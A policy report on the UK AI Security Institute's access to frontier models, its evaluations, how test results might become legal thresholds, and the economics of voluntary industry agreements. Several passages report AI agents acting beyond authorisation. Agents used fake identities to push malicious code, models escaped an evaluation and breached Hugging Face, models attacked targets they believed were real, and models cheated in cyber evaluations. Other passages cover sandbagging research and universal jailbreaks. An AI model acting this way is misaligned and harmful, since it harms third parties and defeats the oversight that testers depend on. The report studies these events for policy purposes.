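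A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July, Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI had evaluated all the recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no other country outside the United States had such access to closed models before release. He also said that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained early access through a statute. He argued that Britain had got its access by building "state capacity", and that anyone who wanted to change the method had to show that the result would be better.

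Narayan did not rule out putting the arrangement into law. But in the same evidence he called Britain's ability to get access to models "very tenuous", and events within two months proved him right.

### The autumn of 2026

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners only on 1 September. About a week later, the *Financial Times* reported that AISI had not received the model beforehand, although comparable American organisations had. The newspaper called this the first time that a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch, which seems to conflict with the committee's findings in 2024. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said only that it was a first for Anthropic. The Cabinet Office did not dispute the report. A spokesperson told IT Pro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra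 before its public release the previous week.

Mythos 5.1 updated a model that AISI already knew, but results from the previous version may be a poor guide to the new one, because a modest improvement can make a model much more dangerous at long tasks. If the 32 steps of the simulated attack were equally hard and independent, a model that succeeded at each step about 96 per cent of the time would finish the attack three times in ten. At 98 per cent, it would finish more than half the time. Mythos 5.1 also had relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro.

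Three weeks later the problem appeared to spread. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until American officials had tested them. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

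The public record for the main models of 2026 is uneven:

| Model | Did AISI have it before release? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, but AISI could not verify the final configuration | Maynard, at the Business and Trade Committee |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, with little time for tests | A minister, in Hansard; Maynard on the time |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Cabinet Office statement to IT Pro |
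| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No | *Financial Times* report; de Zoete's acknowledgement, in Stan |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Reportedly not | Politico's sources, in Kelly; no confirmation from either company |

When the Mythos 5.1 story broke, it was reasonable to treat it as one company's decision about one model, because AISI had just tested Astra and Anthropic had shared its models earlier in the year. The Next Web proposed waiting for the next launch, and said AISI would be losing the access its work depends on if Anthropic's next frontier model also failed to reach it and OpenAI followed suit. If Politico's sources were right, both happened within a fortnight.

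Pressure from Washington explains more of the evidence. Anthropic announced that it was limiting Mythos 5.1 to "a set of U.S. organizations" and working with the US government to widen access. A senior American official told Politico that the administration already had a policy of reviewing every new frontier model first, because the developers were American companies. Astra fits this explanation if American testers had finished with it before AISI began. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026), the White House had been deciding which companies could use new models since at least July, and in June it had briefly used export controls to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI.

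Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected this to last. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treated its lead in AI as a security asset. Preston Byrne, a lawyer, instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. The official quoted by Politico gave a different reason, which would apply to any foreign tester.

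Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, drew the most sweeping conclusion. He wrote that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. He was right that Britain could not compel companies to give it access. But a British law would probably apply only to models offered in Britain, and Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. A law might have helped the institute get access to Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models if their developers wanted British customers immediately, though they would then have had to choose between a delay in Britain and a dispute with the White House. The episode is therefore strong evidence that voluntary access is unreliable, but it gives less support to the claim that a British law would have secured access.

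American policy then seems to have changed again. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn its request, so developers could again share models with AISI before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about this, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reported change would only allow companies to share their models, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether they have resumed doing so, because the British government does not comment on access.

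On 13 October, MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists the lack of statutory power over model access as one of ten gaps in Britain's rules. It lists the power to stop a model as a separate item, since a state could have the right to inspect every model without being able to block any.

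Burnham told MPs on 30 November that he wanted independent experts to check how developers manage risk, possibly by working inside the developers' laboratories. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee behind the report, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator published about it. Embedded experts would see more than AISI does now, but unless the terms changed, the company could still decide what they could tell the public.

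### Developers and models outside the arrangement

Narayan listed three companies in July. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were not among them, and in January the government had declined to say whether either had given AISI its latest model. Meta may still share something with AISI, but no official statement supports the idea that AISI sees every frontier model before release.

AISI does not need permission to study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run after release, and it can examine their internal workings more freely than those of most closed models. By the time it studies one, though, users may have made thousands of copies, and the developer cannot recall them or force anyone to install a fix. Narayan told MPs that very capable open models were coming out of China, where Britain has no legal reach, so Britain would have to strengthen its defences as well as test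 models.

Tests on closed models, like the one on Mythos Preview, give banks, hospitals and government departments time to prepare if open models reach the same abilities some months later. AISI can give this warning only if it has access to the closed model.

### When the tests themselves went wrong

AISI had a serious accident between 25 and 28 July 2026, when it ran a cyber challenge 122 times to test how well several models could complete it. In ten of those runs, AI agents (models that can act through software tools) took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised and that affected real people and organisations. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent used invented online identities to press a volunteer to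 accept malicious code into a real software project. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of harm from any of the actions.

AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the most that the models could do. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI accepted in its report of 4 August that its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would behave this way in an ordinary product, but they do show that a tester who removes a developer's safeguards needs others to replace them.

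AISI could instead have let the agents reach only the outside addresses that the challenge required, or built convincing copies of the services they might use. Copies cost money and may be less realistic, but errors made in a sealed environment don't affect outside systems.

Someone with the authority to stop the agents also has to watch them while they work. AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, the last day of the runs, when its security team noticed data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that conceals where traffic comes from. Agents may therefore have been acting on outside systems for up to three days before anyone noticed.

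Testers cannot rely on the model to recognise the limits of a test. In Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues' *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI researchers recreated the challenge in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. The researchers advise evaluators to take such behaviour seriously even when a model believes it is in a simulation, since the belief may be wrong or may serve as an excuse.

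AISI deserves credit for publishing its account within a week of the discovery, but it also investigated its own mistake. Any tester might be tempted to skip precautions under pressure to finish before a launch, so a body that runs dangerous experiments needs someone independent to approve its containment plans and decide when it must disclose a failure to outsiders.

Burnham's proposal might move the tests into developers' laboratories, but that would not remove the danger. On 21 July, a week before AISI found its own breach, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a cyber evaluation through an unknown flaw in the testing system and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

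## How test results become rules that can be written and enforced

Even a flawless test shows only what one model did on one set of tasks, with particular tools and a particular amount of computing power. Lawmakers writing a statute still have to decide which developers it binds, what triggers a duty, which test applies, what result is good enough and who checks. AISI's published work helps most with choosing the test, but lawmakers must themselves decide how much risk the public should bear.

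### What AISI has measured

For its first two years, the AI Security Institute (AISI) shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) was its first public analysis of how models were changing. By late November 2026, AISI had added many separate studies to its publication index, *Updates on AISI's work*, but no second edition of the report.

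AISI's methods range from automatically marked questions to simulated computer networks that a model must attack on its own. AISI also runs trials with people. In one, non-experts tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). On AISI's private biology and chemistry question sets, the best models scored up to 60 per cent higher than people with doctorates.

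The cyber results come closest to something a statute could use, because the AI Security Institute (AISI) expresses them as the time a human expert would need for the same work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, explains the method. AISI gives models self-contained hacking tasks, times or estimates how long an expert takes to complete each one, and calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

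In November 2025 AISI estimated that this figure was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, and stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate from the firm Lyptus Research, of 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded AISI's trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

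AISI's experts also pose as attackers and try to get past the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. By December 2025 they had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. Some safeguards had improved a great deal. An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another released six months later. But AISI also found that a recent closed model took five hours to break for biological requests and only 10 minutes for requests of another kind. An open-weight model took 20 minutes.

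More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attack. In data from a public hacking competition, general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them. A legal rule based only on what models can do would therefore treat careful and careless developers alike.

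### The choices a statute has to make

A law on frontier models must first define which models it covers. Computing power is easy to count before anyone has tested a model, but it is a rough guide to danger, and it gets worse as the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls. In a 2026 study listed in its index, the AI Security Institute found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber performance of closed models released four to seven months earlier. A law that covered only the few largest developers would therefore miss others that reached the same abilities soon afterwards. A tested capability is a better measure of danger, but a developer would have to know that the law covered its model before submitting it for the test. In practice, a statute would probably need both, as the government suggested in 2024, with computing power as a simple first filter and capability as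 the deciding criterion.

Parliament would then have to choose which dangers trigger a legal duty. AISI can report that models are improving at cyberattacks, biology and persuasion, but it cannot say which of these deserves a law. Ministers had not agreed on this by the autumn of 2026. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to decide how far rules should go and which risks they should address. Experts also disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are, as Rough (2026) told MPs in the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety*.

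AISI can contribute most to the test itself. It has published its testing software, which other evaluators already use, but it keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret to prevent misuse. That secrecy would be harder to defend if a test had legal consequences, because a developer facing a penalty could fairly ask to see the test it had failed. If the state published the test, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers could learn from it. A workable law would need some confidential way for developers to challenge a result.

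Test results alone cannot determine how much risk a rule should allow. In testing, AI help multiplied the odds of writing a feasible virus procedure by 4.7. To take two invented starting points, if one person in 100 could do it with the internet alone, about one in 22 could do it with AI; if one in five could do it already, more than half could with AI. Someone would still have to judge how many of these people mean harm, how far a written procedure gets them, and how much medical research the country would lose by restricting the model. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds first among the ten gaps it identified, and wrote that such decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

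AISI could also do much of the checking if it had a right to see the final version of a model. To keep developers willing to share with AISI, Parliament could give enforcement to a separate body and leave the measurements to AISI.

### A draft trigger for cyberattacks

Suppose that in November 2025 an official had used AISI's figures to draft a clause requiring developers to send the government evidence of their safeguards before releasing any model that can complete, with 80 per cent reliability, hacking tasks that take a human expert four hours. The official might have chosen four hours as roughly the point at which an untrained attacker could use a model to do half a day of skilled work, but nothing in the data marks that point as the place to set the threshold.

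The four-hour threshold is 15 times Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, or about 3.9 doublings. At one doubling every eight months, models would have reached it in spring 2028, which left plenty of time to pass a Bill; at one every 4.7 months, they would have reached it in spring 2027. AISI had warned that its trends were not forecasts, and Mythos Preview almost certainly passed the threshold in spring 2026, since it completed every one of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, and those take an expert at least eight hours.

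The same result shows how a test can saturate, meaning that models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Only six tasks in the suite take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. If the clause had imposed stricter duties at 40 hours, AISI's suite could not have shown which models those duties applied to. A statute that names a particular test will therefore go out of date when the test does. The usual remedy is an enabling power, a clause that lets ministers make detailed rules later by secondary legislation, so that officials can replace the test without a new Act.

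The draft clause also doesn't specify how much computing power testers should use on each attempt. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the latest models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a figure for them. In its simulated network attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and thought that more would probably still have helped. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models, found that performance kept rising with the computing power used on each attempt, with no observed plateau. Whoever sets the limit therefore partly decides which models the law covers.

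Test results depend on the tester's skill as well as on spending. When AISI improved one model's scaffold (the tools and instructions that help it act), the model reached a 25 per cent success rate with about 13 per cent of the tokens it had needed before. A developer that wanted to stay below a legal threshold could therefore run an honest test with a mediocre scaffold. To prevent this, the clause would have to require a serious attempt to bring out the model's full ability, or let an outside tester make one.

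Officials could instead base the trigger on the simulated network attacks, which are closer to real ones. A later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for the version AISI tested earlier, so the law would have to apply to new versions of a model as well as to new models. Ten attempts also leave a lot to chance. If the law applied to any model that succeeded at least five times in ten, it would cover a model with a true success rate of 40 per cent 37 per cent of the time, and miss one with a true rate of 60 per cent 17 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts and a threshold of 50 successes, both errors would fall below 3 per cent, at ten times the cost.

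A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It might deliberately underperform, which the AI Security Institute (AISI) calls sandbagging. In 2025 AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no model that reasoned about doing badly on purpose, though in a few cases models noticed that they were being evaluated and acted differently. The search relied on what models wrote down while they worked, so it could have missed a model that sandbagged without writing about it. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent confined to its research platform had worked out the institute's name. Three months later it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which, unlike sandbagging, can raise scores.

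A better clause would depend less on a single score. For instance, it could presume that the duty applies to any model that matches or beats a listed model on current tests, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. The clause would then keep working as models saturate older tests. Parliament or ministers would still have to choose the first model on the list.

### Where the findings have gone

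So far AISI's results have mostly led to action that needs no law. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, which developers could then fix in private. It is hard to say how much of the improvement in safeguards is due to AISI, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were also adding new layers of defence of their own.

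Other findings reach businesses through the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice on cyber threats and has used AISI's work. AISI also writes guidance for developers. In February 2025 it set out principles for testing safeguards, and in October 2026 it published its view of the technical practices that frontier developers most urgently need. A drafter could turn this guidance into legal duties more easily than a chart of rising scores, because the guidance already describes what a company should do.

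In its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the UK government made a broader promise to use the findings "to inform policy decisions". AISI's results may well change officials' decisions, but outsiders would never know. A claim that the institute leads to better law needs firmer evidence, such as a legal threshold taken from its tests or a minister citing a result as the reason for a clause.

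### The Crime and Policing Act 2026

The best place to look for such evidence is the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act 2023 by regulation to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content. The detailed duties therefore depend on secondary legislation. MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026) reported that chatbots were "set to be brought into scope" of the rules on illegal content, and Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* predicted that the government would use the power.

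Ministers sought the power after a scandal in which people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent. Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*, reports that Ofcom, the communications regulator, admitted it lacked the power to deal with this, and that the government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole". In March ministers added the power to a Bill already before Parliament. The House of Lords went further and voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* explains that the government preferred to extend the existing regulatory regime.

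None of this required laboratory testing, because the images were public, the law already treated such images as illegal, and the regulator had identified the gap. AISI's tests would have mattered more if Parliament had wanted to set a level of risk, but the power depends on whether content is illegal, which is a question for lawyers.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had evidence about a different harm from chatbots. It wrote in its 2025 report that over a third of British citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and it had begun to study emotional dependence. Lorna Woods, a law professor at Essex University, told Yan that the Bill's scope limited any chatbot rule to illegal activity, although chatbots also raised problems of addiction and mental health. Ministers legislated where they had a suitable Bill, but that Bill could not cover emotional dependence.

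AISI may have had more influence on another part of the Act. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a new offence covering AI models optimised to make child sexual abuse images. AISI was working with the government on such material by December 2025, so it may have advised on the detail, but the government's published explanation doesn't link the offence to a test result. The Act is good evidence that Parliament will regulate AI after a visible harm, but it gives little support to the idea that AISI's measurements lead to rules.

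### Whether a law has to wait for evidence

The government's 2024 conditions required ministers to be confident, before any binding measure, that it would significantly reduce risk without unduly slowing innovation. Researchers have argued over how high such a bar should be. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, mostly American academics, wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. In a 2025 article in *Science*, cited in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), Bommasani and 19 co-authors asked how policy could speed up the production of evidence. A high standard clearly makes sense for a ban or a licensing system, because such rules are expensive and, as the draft cyber trigger shows, a threshold can go badly wrong even when it starts from careful measurements.

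The best-known reply, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), argues that the available evidence is biased. Companies disclose what suits them, as when Microsoft patched the erratic behaviour of its Bing chatbot in 2023 and never published a report on the causes. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and many have worked for the industry or been funded by it. A rare disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine times before it exploded.

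Casper and colleagues separate substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because documentation and reporting requirements produce the missing knowledge.

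Casper and colleagues also point out that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation, and that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they do not show that the argument is wrong. The two camps are also closer than the tone suggests. Bommasani's group proposed its standard for highly committal policy, and also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. It left open whether the state should compel any of these measures, while Casper and colleagues would make most of them compulsory.

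In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and AISI helped to organise, described the underlying problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on weak evidence may adopt measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed to a danger that arrives quickly. Reporting duties ease this dilemma because the reports help to show the danger if it is real, and if it is not, the state can repeal the duties after companies have done only some extra paperwork.

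Casper and colleagues list 15 measures of this kind, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reports. In February 2025 they credited Britain with one, the institute itself. The government's conditions help to explain this because they set the same test for all binding measures, so the government needs as much confidence to require accident reports as to impose a ban.

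Some of the measures would have bigger drawbacks than Casper and colleagues acknowledge. Registering a model takes little work, but a proper outside assessment can require deep access to the model, which risks leaks. Companies might also look less hard for dangers if they had to report whatever they found. Casper and colleagues answer that lawyers already advise companies not to put dangers in writing, and that only a duty to document them will change this. Their answer is convincing if the law requires companies to look for dangers as well as report them.

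Britain has recently considered a small law of this type. Companies that tested whether their models could produce child abuse images risked breaking the law. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in a letter to another peer that this prevented developers from identifying when their safeguards failed. The government therefore proposed a legal defence for such testing during the passage of the Crime and Policing Bill. The defence was meant to let people find out how often models failed, so ministers did not need to know this before proposing it.

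They had nothing comparable for accidents with frontier models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Onwurah asked the minister, in a House of Commons letter of 4 September, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought them adequate. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting as another of its ten gaps. Three years after the government founded an institute to learn about these models, developers still had no general duty to tell the institute when a model got out of control.

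## Why firms cooperate, and what the threat of a law adds

AISI depends on developers' cooperation, and fear of a law could be one reason they cooperate. Economists have studied this motive since the 1990s, mostly in agreements between governments and polluters, and their results are awkward for a government that wants several years of cooperation before it legislates.

### What a threat is worth

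Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a regulator who offers a polluting firm a deal. If the firm agrees to clean up, no law follows. If it refuses, the legislature passes a law with probability p, which would cost the firm an amount L. The firm therefore accepts voluntary measures as long as:

cost of the voluntary measures ≤ p × L

Suppose a law would cost a developer £50 million and has a 60 per cent chance of passing. The developer will spend up to £30 million on voluntary measures to avoid it. If the chance is 10 per cent, the developer will spend at most £5 million.

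In an earlier version, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli showed that a regulator and a single firm can always find a deal that benefits both. One reason is that the first precautions are usually the cheapest. Suppose the law would require ten units of protection, and the cost in millions of pounds is half the square of the number of units, so that ten units cost £50 million. If the chance of a law is 60 per cent, a regulator that refuses a deal can expect six units on average. The firm would rather provide up to 7.7 units than risk the law, so both prefer a deal between six and 7.7 units. At 10 per cent, the range is from one unit to 3.2. When the chance of a law falls from 60 to 10 per cent, the regulator therefore loses between about three-fifths and five-sixths of the protection, depending on how well it bargains.

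Building expertise before legislating requires firms to cooperate for years while ministers hold the law back, and firms can treat each delay as evidence that the law will never come. If the chance of a law starts at 60 per cent and falls by a third with every parliamentary session that ends without one, the £30 million falls to £20 million after one session, £13 million after two and less than £9 million after three. The measures that firms then drop could include giving AISI the access it needs, in which case delaying the law would reduce the knowledge that the delay was meant to produce.

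AISI's work could offset this by making a law easier to draft and so more likely to pass. But expertise also helps officials write a law that costs firms less, which gives firms less to fear. If good advice cut the developer's cost from £50 million to £30 million, Parliament would have to be certain to legislate for the threat to be worth £30 million again.

The firm in the model pays because its payment removes the threat of a law. The British government's 2024 response, however, predicted an eventual law but also set conditions that ruled one out while voluntary measures worked. A developer that believed the prediction had little to gain by cooperating. If good behaviour only lowered the chance of a law from 60 to 40 per cent, it would be worth £10 million to the developer. The developer had more reason to cooperate if it believed the conditions, but its cooperation would then have been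 the government's reason not to legislate. The threat therefore produces the most effort when firms expect voluntary measures to replace a law, which is the outcome that critics of the British approach fear.

### Broken promises and free riders

Segerson and Miceli assumed that a firm keeps its side of the deal. In *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, Glachant (2004) dropped this assumption, because hardly any such agreements are legally binding. His regulator can punish a broken promise only by going to the legislature, which takes time. The firm keeps its promise if:

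cost of the promise ≤ δ × (cost of the law + cost of lobbying to weaken it)

Here δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the firm gives to future costs. If the law would cost £50 million and the lobbying £5 million, a firm that counts future costs at half their value would break any promise costing more than £27.5 million. It might still sign, to postpone the law. AI developers may be drawn to this strategy, since a few months' lead over a rival can matter more to them than the cost of a law several years away.

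Lobbying makes a law weaker, which is an argument for using a voluntary agreement instead. But a weaker law is also a milder punishment for firms that break the agreement. Glachant concluded that governments should use such agreements very selectively.

Agreements among several firms also invite free-riding. If the deal prevents a law, every firm escapes the law, including those that did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the effort to others. Segerson and Miceli found that this makes a deal less likely. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, nevertheless found that some firms will take part when the whole industry faces an emissions tax. Free-riding is less of a problem in frontier AI because there are only a handful of leading developers, and a refusal by even one could revive the case for a law.

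### Doing just enough to stop a campaign

Pressure for a law can also come from the public, but people who want one have to inform themselves, organise and lobby, which takes time and money. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* that firms exploit this by restraining themselves just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble.

A simple version appears in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, by Lyon and Maxwell (2004). If a law would bring the public a benefit B, a campaign costs k, and its chance of success is p, firms can prevent the campaign by providing voluntary benefits worth:

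V = B − k/p

Suppose a law would be worth £100 million to the public and a campaign for it has a 60 per cent chance of success. If the campaign costs £12 million, firms must provide £80 million of benefits to prevent it. If it costs £30 million, they must provide £50 million, and if it costs £60 million or more, they need not provide anything.

When campaigning is cheap, society gains because the public receives £80 million of protection for certain instead of a 60 per cent chance of £100 million, and nobody pays for a campaign. When a campaign would cost £30 million, the public gets only £50 million of protection. This is less than the £60 million it could expect from campaigning, so it comes out ahead only because it saves the £30 million.

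Society can end up worse off if the public underestimates the danger, because firms then need to satisfy only the people who are worried. It can also lose if the government would have legislated without a campaign. Firms may also reverse their voluntary measures. Lyon and Maxwell assumed that these measures are irreversible, as they might be when a factory installs new equipment. But an AI developer can withdraw access to its models once its critics stop campaigning, and the critics would then have to organise again.

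AISI's published findings could make campaigning easier by giving campaigners evidence they would otherwise have to gather themselves. According to the formula, developers would then have to do more.

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in the United States, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Firms cut their releases faster in states with more conservation group members. This fits the theory, though those states may also differ in other ways that affect pollution.

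Lyon and Maxwell later showed that a stronger threat can reduce voluntary effort. Suppose campaigning for a law costs a tenth of what the law is worth to the public. Under their formulas, firms that face a 12 per cent chance of the law do about a sixth of what it would require. At 40 per cent they do nothing, because satisfying the campaigners would cost more than taking the chance that the law fails. At 80 per cent they do seven-eighths of what it would require. The relationship is smoother in Segerson and Miceli's model because their regulator will settle for less when the threat is weak.

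Firms may also do more as a precaution when they are unsure how strong their opponents are. Lyon and Maxwell suggested this could explain why some American companies cut greenhouse gas emissions while the Bush administration opposed compulsory limits. A vague promise of a British AI law might therefore have influenced developers more than the law's low chance of passing would imply.

### Evidence from chemicals and metal finishing

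In 1989 the American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a voluntary programme without penalties. Five years earlier, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, says the industry also created the programme partly to avoid costly government intervention. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets, assessed their own progress and did not have to let outsiders check it.

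King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), examined 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the total with that expected of a plant of the same size and line of business. Dirtier firms were more likely to be members of the programme. Members improved no faster than other firms, and in some of the tests more slowly. That gap was no longer statistically significant after allowing for fixed differences between firms, so the study is better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

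Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by almost half over the period. Members' progress alone would probably have made the programme look like a success. King and Lenox could compare members with other firms because a federal law required plants to report their toxic releases. Britain has no equivalent register for frontier AI, so it is much harder to tell whether voluntary cooperation there is working.

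Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants over a longer period and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join, partly by using their membership of the trade association before the programme existed. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. The companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), found that membership made accidents less likely. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an explosion destroys a firm's own property and may kill its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people.

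Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the programme began. Firms can therefore have good reason to join a voluntary scheme that does little for the public.

Outside inspectors may not be enough to fix such a scheme. Responsible Care made independent certification compulsory in 2005, but Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant average effect on accidents.

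American metal finishers, who coat and plate metal parts, could join a voluntary programme while they were under threat of regulation. In 1995 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on their wastewater. At the end of 1997 it launched a programme that offered free technical help to firms that adopted its targets, which included halving the metals they released to air and water. *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2009) compared 199 facilities, 65 of them members. Over the whole period, membership made little or no difference to emissions, although members improved faster in the later years. The threat of regulation was associated with large cuts in emissions by both members and non-members.

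The agency proposed tougher limits in 2001, and the facilities responded strongly again. In 2003 it exempted metal finishers altogether, because its analysis showed the rule would close half of the small independent shops. The threat appears to have worked for years even though the rule never applied to the industry. This evidence is a correlation, and other pressures on metal finishers may explain part of the cuts. The threat was also much stronger than a minister's statement that a law will be necessary one day, because the agency had published a detailed proposal that gave firms something definite to fear.

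Threats and rewards may do more to bring firms into a scheme than to change what they do once they join. Resources (2007), a magazine on environmental economics, compared voluntary programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Stronger incentives greatly increased participation, but every energy programme cut emissions or energy use by less than 10 per cent, typically about 5 per cent. Danish firms received a rebate on their carbon tax if they signed an energy agreement and had to repay it if they broke the agreement, but estimates of the savings ranged from only 2 to 8 per cent.

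Researchers still disagree about whether voluntary programmes work in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some who find them quite effective and others who find them useless or harmful. The metal-finishing study is the most relevant of these to Britain because it separates the effect of a programme from that of a threat, and its results suggest the threat mattered more.

### Reasons that need no threat

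AISI's access improved between 2024 and the summer of 2026, even though no British law appeared. This suggests that fear of such a law was not the main reason developers cooperated. Laws in other places may have kept pressure on them, but developers also had reasons of their own.

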